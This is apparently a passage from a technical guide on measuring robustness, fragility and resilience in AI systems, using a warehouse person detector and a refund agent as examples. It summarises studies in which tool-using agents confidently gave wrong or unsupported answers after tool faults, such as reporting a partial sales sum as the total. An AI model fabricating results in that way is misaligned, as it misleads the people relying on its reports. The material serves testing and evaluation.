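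For any two of the three properties, the table contains all four combinations of high and low, so a good rating on one property doesn't guarantee a good or bad rating on another. These combinations may be less evenly spread among real products, since an engineer who takes care over one property may well take care over the others.

The contrast setting matters because a trained detector on its own usually keeps no information from earlier pictures, so it performs as it did before once the fog has gone. Resilience is worth testing when something carries over from the bad period, such as a stuck setting, a wet lens or, for the refund agent, a half-finished payment. If the requirement had allowed 10 misses instead of 5, unit A would never have lost acceptable performance, and the test would not have shown whether its resilience was good.

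### What antifragility would require

Taleb introduced the term "antifragility" for things that gain from stress. Delseny and colleagues quote his definition of it as "a convex response to a stressor or source of harm" over some range of variation, so that more variability brings a benefit. They compare it to hormesis, in which small doses of a poison benefit an organism.

Tolerating stress doesn't meet this standard. A detector that misses 2 people in clear air and 2 in fog is robust. One that fails in fog but goes back to missing 2 when the air clears is resilient. Neither detector has improved as a result of the fog.

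A convex response isn't enough by itself to show antifragility either. A detector might miss 2 out of 100 people in clear air, 30 in light fog and 40 in medium fog. It would average 30 misses in steady light fog but only 21 if conditions alternated evenly between clear air and medium fog, so over this range it does better when conditions vary, even though fog always harms it. Because it can't miss more than 100 people, the curve of its losses must flatten somewhere if thicker fog keeps making it worse, and a bad enough detector will show this pattern. Evidence for antifragility should therefore also show that performance during or after stress is better than it would have been without stress.

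In 2021, Delseny and colleagues knew of no AI model that was antifragile in Taleb's sense. Some people had suggested stochastic learning, which uses randomness during training, as an example, but Delseny and colleagues considered such claims debatable or incomplete. Their white paper covers only models that finish training before they go into use. The parameters of such a model no longer change, so encountering fog cannot improve it.

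Pravin and colleagues apply the word "antifragile" to parts of a model. They removed groups of parameters from trained image classifiers and measured accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures altered to cause mistakes. They called parameters antifragile if the network did better than a set baseline once those parameters were removed. Retraining only the robust and antifragile parameters improved the accuracy of two families of networks on the altered pictures. This may be a useful way to make a network more robust, but it doesn't show that the whole network gains from being attacked. A network that improves when it loses a parameter may just have had a harmful parameter.

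In the warehouse, the best candidate for a system that benefits from stress would be a detector that engineers keep retraining on the people it missed. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" because each release aims to outperform the last. But an improvement after a foggy month might come from the extra photographs rather than the fog. To find out, the team could retrain one copy on 1,000 pictures from foggy days and another on 1,000 from clear days, then test both on new pictures from the full operating envelope. If the first copy did better, that would be evidence that stress had helped the retraining process, but not that the detector benefits from stress on its own. The team would also have to weigh the gain against the people the detector missed during the fog.

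## Measuring robustness and fragility

A robustness test compares how a system performs with and without a stressor. The tester works through five steps:

1. Choose the stressors and the levels of each.
2. Check that the stress leaves the right answer unchanged.
3. Measure how much results vary without any stress.
4. Run the same cases at every level.
5. Report the result at each level and the worst case, along with any average.

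Fragility needs no separate test, because testers can calculate it from the results at each level. Figures for the running examples are again illustrative.

### Choosing stressors and levels

The stressors should come from the operating envelope. For the camera component, they include dim light and, now that the warehouse has a cold store, fog. Each stressor's levels should range from conditions where the detector works well to conditions where it clearly fails. If the detector still finds everyone at the highest level, the team learns only that its limit is somewhere above that.

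For years, the standard stress test for image classifiers was ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019. It applies 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to a large set of photographs at five severity levels, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests how well models handle unfamiliar corruptions, as its designers intended. Early models were trained on clean photographs, so blurred ones were new to them. Current models are trained on vast web collections that already contain blurred, noisy and foggy pictures, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the corruptions more than an ability to handle new ones.

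Their replacement uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They set the distortion levels so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to guessing. Scores for nine models trained on the same web collection had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other common benchmarks, so the new test separates models better. The best of the 58 models tested matched or beat the best of 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to view each picture.

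A warehouse team that only wants to know whether its detector works in fog can ignore whether the detector was trained on foggy photographs. The training data matters if the team also wants to claim that the detector would cope with conditions nobody tested. Training on corrupted pictures can produce a model that handles those corruptions and few others, according to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025). To support the wider claim, testers should keep some stressors, such as dust on the lens, secret from the developers.

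### Checking that the right answer is unchanged

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* classifies common corruptions as "safe" because they preserve the true label even when they change the pixels substantially. High-severity corruptions do not always preserve the label, however. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object.

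The warehouse team can check its foggy pictures by asking annotators who haven't seen the clear versions to find the people in them. Suppose 100 people stand in dense fog, the annotators find 85 of them, and the detector finds 68, all among those 85. The detector has found 80% of the people the annotators could see, but the vehicle could still hit the 15 they missed. The team should therefore report both 68 out of 100, which describes the risk in the aisle, and 68 out of 85, which is a fairer measure of the detector.

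Rephrased instructions need to be checked for changes of meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each task, then filtered out formatting errors and very short results. Those filters would not catch a change of meaning. In one of their printed examples, the original customer has three checked bags, but the paraphrase says only that the customer will have three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. An agent that read it that way and booked no checked bags would be marked wrong, even though its reading was reasonable. The example comes from a stronger paraphrase setting than the one used for their main results, but a tester should still have a person read at least a sample of the paraphrases.

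### Run-to-run variation

The refund agent sometimes fails an ordinary request by chance. If a tester runs a request once normally and once with a tool timeout, and only the second run fails, the timeout may not have caused the failure. Testers therefore first need to run each request several times under identical conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues turn such repeats into a score for outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the score for that task is

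(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that fails everything is perfectly consistent, so this score has to appear beside accuracy.

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 60% of runs on 100 requests. The first always succeeds on the same 60 requests and scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every request and would score 0.04 if the tester could repeat each request indefinitely. The shop could manage the first agent much more easily by sending the other 40 kinds of request to staff.

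With only five runs per request, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average, because chance alone often produces four or five matching results. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, and using few runs makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is.

Testers can reduce the randomness in a language model's output by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. Some variation remains because the order of calculations on a busy server can change how numbers are rounded. The detector's results vary with the people and scenes in the test. Using the same people at every fog level keeps that variation out of the comparison.

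### Degradation curves and worst cases

A degradation curve plots performance against the level of stress. The table shows points on the curves for two detectors that the warehouse might buy, with performance measured as the number of people each detector finds out of 100.

| Fog level | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 97 | 95 |
| 2 | 96 | 92 |
| 3 | 93 | 88 |
| 4 | 74 | 85 |

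Both detectors find an average of 90 people over the four levels of fog. If the requirement is to find at least 90, detector A meets it up to level 3 and detector B only up to level 2. But at level 4, the worst fog, B finds 11 more people than A. The better choice depends on how often the cold store reaches level 4 and whether something else stops the vehicle when it does, neither of which the average measures.

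The average also depends on which levels the team picked. Adding another level of light mist would raise it for both detectors. And "level 4" doesn't mean the same thing for different stressors. In *SwordBench*, the image model CLIP visibly degraded from severity 3 under one kind of noise and from severity 4 under another.

Worst-case results are sensitive to chance, as are results on small slices. If a detector has the same 5% chance of missing a person in each of 20 conditions, and the team tests 100 people in each, the worst condition will typically show about nine misses. The team should therefore test that condition again on new pictures and report the second result.

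### Retained and absolute accuracy

The usual summary of robustness is retained accuracy, which is accuracy under stress divided by accuracy without it.

| System | Without stress | Under stress | Retained | Failures per 100 under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.57 | 95% | 43 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.80 | 89% | 20 |

The first system retains more of its accuracy, but the second is more accurate in both conditions and fails less than half as often under stress. A buyer choosing between them should look at absolute accuracy. Retained accuracy is more useful to the developers of the second system, because its failures double under stress and the developers may be able to fix the cause.

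Rabanser and colleagues use retained accuracy as their robustness score, but cap it at 1:

R = min(accuracy under stress / baseline accuracy, 1)

The cap stops a lucky result under stress from counting as extra robustness, but it also biases the score slightly downward. If a stressor has no effect, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, and the cap lowers only the high results. For example, if the ratio varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the capped score will average about 0.96 for an agent that the stressor doesn't affect.

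Small drops in accuracy take many runs to confirm. Suppose the refund agent handles 180 of 200 requests correctly in normal conditions and 172 of 200 when its tools are slow. It has retained 96% of its accuracy, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if slow tools had no effect.

### Success on every paraphrase

An average success rate can also hide which tasks fail. Suppose a tester gives an agent ten refund requests in five wordings each. The agent handles five of the requests correctly in all five wordings and the other five in only three wordings. It succeeds in 25 + 15 = 40 of 50 runs, or 80%, but handles only 50% of the requests correctly in every wording.

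An average pass rate of 80% across five wordings is compatible with anything from 0% to 80% of requests passing in all five. The share is 0% if every request fails in exactly one wording, and 80% if two of the ten requests fail in every wording and the rest never fail. The shop should therefore publish both the average and the share of requests that pass in every wording.

Neither number shows that the wording caused the failures. An agent that is unaffected by wording and has an 80% chance of success on every run would pass all five only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. To check whether chance could explain the failures, the tester also runs the original wording five times. If about half of the requests still fail at least once, it could. The tester can then take a wording that failed and run it another 20 times. Nineteen successes would suggest that the earlier failure was bad luck, while six would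 suggest that the wording caused it.

### The local robustness radius

The tests so far sample a few levels of stress. For small changes to a single picture, testers can ask for something stricter, which is the smallest change that alters the answer. For an input x that a model f classifies correctly, the local robustness radius is

r(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

It is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. ("Inf" means the greatest lower bound, which covers cases where inputs come arbitrarily close to the limit without reaching it.) A common measure of this distance is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

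Suppose the detector finds a worker standing in an aisle. An attack, a program that searches for harmful changes, makes the detector miss him without changing any pixel value by more than 6 steps. The radius is the distance to the nearest harmful change, so it is at most 6. A verifier, a program that constructs proofs about a model, then proves that no change of up to 2 steps makes the detector miss him. The proof covers every picture within that distance, including those no attack has tried, so the radius is at least 2.

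The team now knows that the radius lies between 2 and 6. If another attack fails at 5 steps, this range doesn't change, because a better attack might have succeeded. If the verifier runs out of time at 3 steps, the range doesn't change either.

Verifiers calculate the range of values that each unit in the network could take when the pixels vary, then carry those ranges forward to the output. In a tiny example network, an internal value x can be anything from −1 to 1. Two units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the network reports a person when the score 1.5 − a − b is above zero. Each unit can reach 1, so a simple calculation puts the lowest score at 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the network will always report a person.

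But a and b can never both be above zero. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases, one unit is zero in each case and the score is never below 0.5, which completes the proof. In a real network, a verifier may need to split on thousands of units, and each split can double the number of cases.

### What verifiers can currently prove

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that splitting cases in this way remains the leading approach. For each problem in the competition, the organisers give 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a time-out, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer.

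One set of problems came from image classifiers that developers had trained to be provably robust. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures per network. The table shows four of the six networks. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and TinyImageNet pictures are 64 pixels wide.

| Pictures and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy without changes | Proven correct under any such change | Timed out |
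|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Time-outs can prevent a tester from ranking two networks. For the network in the first row, the true share of pictures that survive every permitted change is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on the results for the pictures that timed out. For the wide network it is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust.

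The competition problems closest to the camera component are much simpler than the component itself. The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, an older model, and takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. Another set of problems concerns an indoor camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifiers can accept large networks, since the competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that classifier allow only a single pixel to change.

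The proofs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools with at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Rounding can cause errors too, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the computers that run the network round their numbers. A counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine and not on another. A team that plans to rely on a proof should run a second verifier and also attack the region that the first marked as safe. If the attack succeeds, either the proof or the verifier's copy of the model contains an error.

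A proof that covers changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel's value provides little evidence about fog, which changes most pixels by far more. One competition problem avoids this limitation by joining a digit classifier to a second network that generates slanted versions of each digit, so the verifier can vary the slant instead of the pixels. A similar proof for fog would cover only the fog that the second network can generate.

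### Fragility as curvature

Since fragility concerns how losses accelerate, testers can measure it by how far a degradation curve bends. Take three equally spaced levels of stress with accuracies A₁, A₂ and A₃, from mildest to most severe. The curvature is

C = (A₁ + A₃)/2 − A₂

For accuracies of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.70, the curvature is the mean of the first and last values minus the middle one, or 0.825 − 0.94 = −0.115. The negative sign means accuracy falls faster at the second step than at the first. A straight decline through 0.95, 0.825 and 0.70 gives zero. If most of the loss comes early, as in 0.95, 0.72 and 0.70, the curvature is +0.105. Testers who work with miss rates have to reverse the signs.

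The figure is also the drop in the detection rate when conditions vary. This detector finds 94% of people in steady fog at the middle level, but 82.5% if the fog is mild half the time and severe the other half, a drop of 11.5 percentage points.

Curvature combines three measurements, each with its own error. With 100 different people at each level, the 95% interval for −0.115 runs from about −0.18 to −0.05, enough to conclude that losses accelerate. With 30 people at each level, it runs from about −0.24 to +0.01, so the decline could be a straight line. An error at the middle level shifts the curvature by its full amount, while an error at either end shifts it by half, so it is often worth adding extra people at the middle level.

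Curvature also depends on the scale used to measure the stress. If accuracy is 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 at settings 1, 2 and 3 of a fog machine, it falls steadily with the setting and the curvature is zero. But if each setting doubles the density of the fog, the densities are 1, 2 and 4, which are not equally spaced. A straight line from 0.95 at density 1 to 0.75 at density 4 gives 0.883 at density 2. The measured accuracy there is 0.85, so the curvature is +0.033, which means that accuracy falls more slowly as the fog gets denser.

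Numbered severity levels, like those of ImageNet-C, have no guaranteed spacing, so it seems best to measure severity with a physical quantity, such as fog density, chosen before testing. If the warehouse has records of how often each fog density occurs, it can skip the curvature and calculate the expected number of misses directly.

A third problem is a cliff, a sudden drop between two levels. Accuracies of 0.94 at level 2 and 0.70 at level 3 could come from a gradual decline or from a collapse at one density. Testing at level 2.5 helps distinguish the two. If the curve bends smoothly, halving the spacing cuts the curvature to about a quarter, or −0.03 here. If accuracy at level 2.5 is 0.93, the curvature over levels 2, 2.5 and 3 is 0.82 − 0.93 = −0.11, almost as large as before. That suggests a cliff between 2.5 and 3. Another test at 2.75 would narrow down its location.

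Curvature is also misleading once a system's accuracy has collapsed. Accuracies of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05 give a curvature of +0.175, because accuracy can't fall much further at the last step. Testers should therefore report curvature together with the accuracies and calculate it over a range where the system is still useful.

Earlier research measured fragility differently. In 2023, Pravin and colleagues removed parameters from image classifiers and tested them on pictures altered with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. They compared accuracy with a baseline that depended on the amount of stress, since a network with every parameter removed can't be expected to match the original. They counted parameters as fragile if removing them took accuracy below the baseline.

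That method would count a steep, straight decline below the baseline as fragile, even though it has no curvature. Pravin and colleagues found that some parameters of a given network design kept the same classification across different image datasets, which may help engineers decide what to retrain. The attack takes only one step, so a more thorough search might have found smaller changes that cause errors.

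### Fifteen agents under stress

Rabanser and colleagues applied many of these measurements to agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and using files. They also attempted the 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after an earlier audit removed the faulty ones.

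Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then applied three kinds of stress. They rewrote each task five ways to imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations. They changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls to tools and other software.

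| Property | How they scored it |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks |
| Path consistency | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, in the mix of actions and in their order |
| Resource consistency | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation divided by mean for resources such as cost and time |
| Robustness | Capped retained accuracy for faults, formats and wording, averaged |
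| Predictability | 1 minus the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

The consistency score is the average of the outcome, path and resource scores. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

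Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low across all models, so an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

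Most models scored close to the maximum for faults and changed formats. Changes in wording made a bigger difference, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can end up doing an entirely different search. The combined robustness score averages the three results, so it can make a serious weakness look minor. An agent that scores 1.00 for faults, 1.00 for formats and 0.70 for wording gets 0.90 overall.

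In recent models, the agents' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Their ability to tell which tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though the study relied on a model judge to detect violations.

The high scores for faults are weaker evidence than the 20% figure suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues print, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that end in a lasting fault is therefore

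0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls has roughly an 81% chance of never seeing one. The pseudocode also returns a lasting fault without carrying out the call. A timeout in this test would always mean that nothing had happened, so it could not reproduce the refund agent's double payment, which requires the tool to pay first and time out afterwards.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and that they used only one set of agent software for each. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Their choice and weighting of measures also depend partly on judgement. For example, a company that has to audit every step may care a lot whether an agent takes the same path each time, while one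 that wants new ideas may prefer it to vary.

With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4% of the result. A shop choosing between two models whose scores differ by a few points should test both on its own requests, with its own tools and the faults those tools produce.

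## Measuring resilience

Resilience depends on timing, so testers have to measure a system before the disturbance, while performance is down, when someone or something notices the problem, during recovery and afterwards. A robustness test, by contrast, can compare a detector's results in fog and in clear air without recording when either occurred. Figures for the running examples are again illustrative.

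### Recovery curves

A recovery curve plots performance against time. Suppose the shop tests two refund systems, each with a success rate of 0.90, and disrupts the order database at minute 2. System A's success rate falls to 0.30, stays there until minute 4 and then rises in a straight line to 0.90 at minute 10. System B's falls to 0.60 and stays there. System A's monitor raises an alert at minute 3, while System B's never does.

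| Measure | Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | Baseline minus the lowest level | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Time to detect | From the disturbance to the first alert about it | 1 minute | No alert |
| Time to recover | From the disturbance to a lasting return to 90% of baseline | 7.1 minutes | Not recovered |
| Recovered level | Performance at the end of the test | 0.90 | 0.60 |

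For both systems, 90% of baseline is 0.81. System A gains 0.10 a minute from minute 4, so it reaches 0.81 at minute 9.1. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies recovery curves to people whose AI assistant becomes unreliable, and uses the same 90% threshold in a chess experiment. If the shop's requirements set an acceptable level, testers should use that level instead.

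The return to good performance has to last, because a system that performs poorly overall can do well for a minute by chance. If System B receives ten requests a minute, it will handle at least nine correctly in about 5% of minutes. Over the eight minutes after the disturbance, it has almost a one in three chance of appearing to recover at least once.

Testers can reduce this noise by sending more requests or repeating the disturbance many times. They could also average over longer periods, but that hides short losses. With five-minute averages, System A's lowest result would be 0.55 instead of 0.30.

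### Retained area and the choice of window

Retained area combines the depth and length of a loss in one number. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) defines it as the area under the actual performance curve divided by the area under the curve expected without a disturbance. Over the first 10 minutes, the areas are:

- System A: 2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.60 = 6.0
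- System B: 2 × 0.90 + 8 × 0.60 = 6.6
- no disturbance: 10 × 0.90 = 9.0

The 0.60 for System A is its average during the six minutes of recovery. System A retains 67% and System B 73%. Over 20 minutes, System A retains 83% (15.0/18.0) and System B 70% (12.6/18.0).

The two systems tie with a 12-minute window. Any shorter window that includes the disturbance favours System B and any longer one favours System A, so a tester who chooses the window after seeing the curves can decide which system scores higher. The team should fix the window beforehand, for example based on how long the shop can tolerate poor service. The starting point also affects the scores. Adding an hour of normal operation before the test would raise the 10-minute scores to 95% and 96%, which would hide most of the disturbance's effect.

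Different losses can have the same area. A system that drops from 0.90 to 0.30 for two minutes loses as much as one that drops from 0.90 to 0.60 for four. *6G Resilience* (2025) makes the same criticism of area scores for wireless networks. *RESMETRIC* (2025) describes a useful addition, the time spent below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, the first system spends two minutes below it and the second spends none.

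The expected curve is not always flat. If harder requests arrive at minute 10, even an undisturbed system might fall to 0.80. In that case, a disturbed system that returns to 0.80 has fully recovered. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that manage congestion in power grids, therefore compares each disturbed agent with an undisturbed one in the same context.

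Resilience measures for software agents often ignore how long recovery takes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists one such measure, the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from initial errors by itself. An agent that needs two extra tool calls to recover gets the same credit as one that needs sixty. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) instead measures the extra work of recovery, including the "state debt" that a disturbance leaves behind.

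### Injecting faults into agents

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. With agents, they usually place a small program, the injector, between the agent and its tools. A test of the refund agent could go as follows:

1. Run the cases with the injector in place but inactive, to get a baseline and check that the injector itself does no harm.
2. Choose a fault, the tool call it affects and how long it lasts.
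3. Restore the same starting data and run the cases again with the fault.
4. Record when the fault started, when the agent reacted and when the tool worked again.
5. Keep sending requests after the fault clears, then compare the final data with the data from the undisturbed run.

| Fault | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Payment tool does not answer | Check whether the payment went through before trying again |
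| Malformed response | Order record arrives without a price | Request it again or refer the case to staff |
| Changed interface | Tool renames the "order" field to "purchase" | Read the new tool description instead of repeating the old call |
| Corrupted stored state | Agent's notes list a refund that never happened | Compare the notes with the payment ledger and correct them |
| Interrupted transaction | Agent's software crashes after paying but before updating the order | Finish the update without paying again |

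*ReliabilityBench* (2026) labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can work after a dropped connection, for example, but not after the provider suspends the account. A permanent fault tests whether the agent finds another route or admits that it can't finish. Testing whether normal service returns requires a fault that clears.

Corrupted state can outlast the fault that caused it. If the order tool returns wrong prices for three minutes and the agent saves them in its notes, the agent can keep refunding the wrong amounts after the tool recovers. Pan and colleagues recommend recording, for each item an agent stores, where it came from, what authority it carries, whether it can be recovered and whether the agent may act on it. With this record, a tester can find every later decision that relied on the wrong prices.

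Agents also encounter different numbers of faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults separately at each tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to encounter one. If each step has a 20% chance of a fault, a three-step task has a 49% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has an 89% chance. Developers can test a repair against exactly the same fault with AgentCheck (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), which replays recorded tool responses and makes live calls only once the agent departs from the recorded run.

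### What agents do when tools fail

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a mix of faults based on problem reports from 1,774 software projects that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of one model and three kinds of agent software. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 under faults, but 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model size and software. A test that recorded only whether the agent finished would have missed most of this drop in performance.

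The larger model kept no larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the margin of error was wide. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the injector active, often because the agent had called no tools. One agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Such an agent looks resilient only because it never depended on the tool. The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery after a fault clears, since only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent.

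In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied whether a tool fault affected one call or was permanent. In their 400 tasks, the faulty tool returned either a visible error or plausible but wrong data. They tested each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned about tool failures. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Visible error, one call | Visible error, permanent | Wrong data, one call | Wrong data, permanent |
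|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76 | 76 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warned | 69 | 65 | 43 | 43 | 34 |

With the standard prompt, both models almost always failed when the data was wrong, even if a second call would have returned the right data. Nothing prompts an agent to retry a call that seems to have worked. The warning helped a lot and barely changed results in runs without faults, so a shop could reasonably keep one in its agent's standing instructions, though it would still need another safeguard against wrong data.

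*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks using real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 6% to 26%. Incomplete data led to such answers most often, in 38% of runs. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total instead of the correct $48,750. When the system denied access to a file, by contrast, agents admitted failure or gave no result in 78% of runs.

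*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of business software, gives a more favourable picture. It found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks, and concluded that agents generally recover from individual errors. This is compatible with the other results, because the study counted only errors that the software reported and would have missed incomplete data that arrived without an error message.

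### Side effects and restored data

An agent can finish its task and still leave the shop's records wrong. None of the lasting tool faults in the study by Rabanser and colleagues hid a completed action, which is what causes the refund agent's double payment. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected this kind of fault. ("Idempotency" means that repeating a request has no further effect.)

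Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 cases and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The test actions included adding an alert and updating a support ticket. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and could check the software's log against a separate record of what happened.

The full version logs each action before sending it and gives it an identifier that the receiving system recognises. After a crash, it queries the receiving system to establish what happened, a step called reconciliation. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Without the log and related safeguards, recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

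When Xu turned off only reconciliation, the software still did not repeat any actions. But in all 100 trials where it crashed just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. For the shop, this would mean no double refunds but many cases in which nobody knew whether the customer had been refunded. A test that only counted duplicates would give this version a perfect score.

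Every recovery succeeded in a separate set of 138 restarts on each platform, with a median time of 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows. The machines differed, so these times do not show that Linux recovers faster. The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When faults interfered with saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The work is a preprint, the same 24 cases recur throughout, and the receiving system was built for the study, so the perfect scores may not carry over to a real payment provider.

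*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways an agent's actions can leave the outside world inconsistent. Testers can turn each into a check on the refund agent.

| Problem | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | Agent pays again after a timeout | Number of payments in the provider's ledger |
| Missing effect | Agent assumes a payment worked and closes the case | A payment for every closed case |
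| Unfounded correction | Agent reverses a charge without knowing whether it went through | A charge for every reversal |
| Leftover effect | Agent abandons an exchange but leaves the courier booked | Bookings and charges for abandoned cases |
| Premature effect | Agent confirms a refund that staff later refuse | Time of the email and of the decision |
| Dependence on a cancelled step | Reply includes a return label that the agent has cancelled | Whether everything in the reply is still valid |
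| Conflicting updates | Two agents change the same order | Result with the updates in either order |
| Outside reaction | Customer throws a lamp away before the agent withdraws its refund offer | What people did before the withdrawal |

The agent's own tools may not provide this evidence. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 MCP tools and found that the standard labels for a tool's behaviour can't fully express any of the guarantees needed to rule out these problems. Testers will often need direct access to the ledger and the order database.

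Restoring a backup can create new errors. Suppose the shop saves its order database at minute 0, the agent pays 30 refunds in the next two minutes, and the database then fails. At minute 5, staff restore the saved copy. The agent works normally again and the recovery curve returns to 0.90, but the database has no record of the 30 refunds. If those customers write again, the agent may pay them twice. The test should therefore include repeat requests after the restoration and compare the restored database with the ledger.

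### Runtime assurance

Some systems recover through runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a learned model to a more dependable alternative, such as the warehouse vehicle's laser scanner.

The Department of Defense guidebook suggests that the monitor check whether the system's current state was rare or absent during training, whether the input or output falls outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change in the input would alter the output. The monitor could use an out-of-distribution score to check the input against the training range, but it has to compute the score while the vehicle is moving.

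Besides checking the monitor, the switch and the alternative themselves, testers have to verify three more things, according to the guidebook:

- The parts don't produce harmful behaviour when they interact.
- If a person is the alternative, attention, fatigue, response time and bias don't cause problems.
- The whole arrangement works with the available power and cooling.

If a system can switch to an alternative when something goes wrong, the alternative needs testing in the conditions that trigger the switch. A laser scanner that works almost perfectly in clear air may do much worse in fog, because the droplets also reflect its light.

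Each part adds a way for the arrangement to fail. Suppose the monitor recognises 95% of dense fog episodes, the switch works in 99% of those, and the scanner keeps the vehicle safe in 98% of the episodes where the switch works. The arrangement then protects people in 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 92% of episodes. Testing the parts separately might not give this figure, because fog thick enough to confuse the scanner may also affect the monitor.

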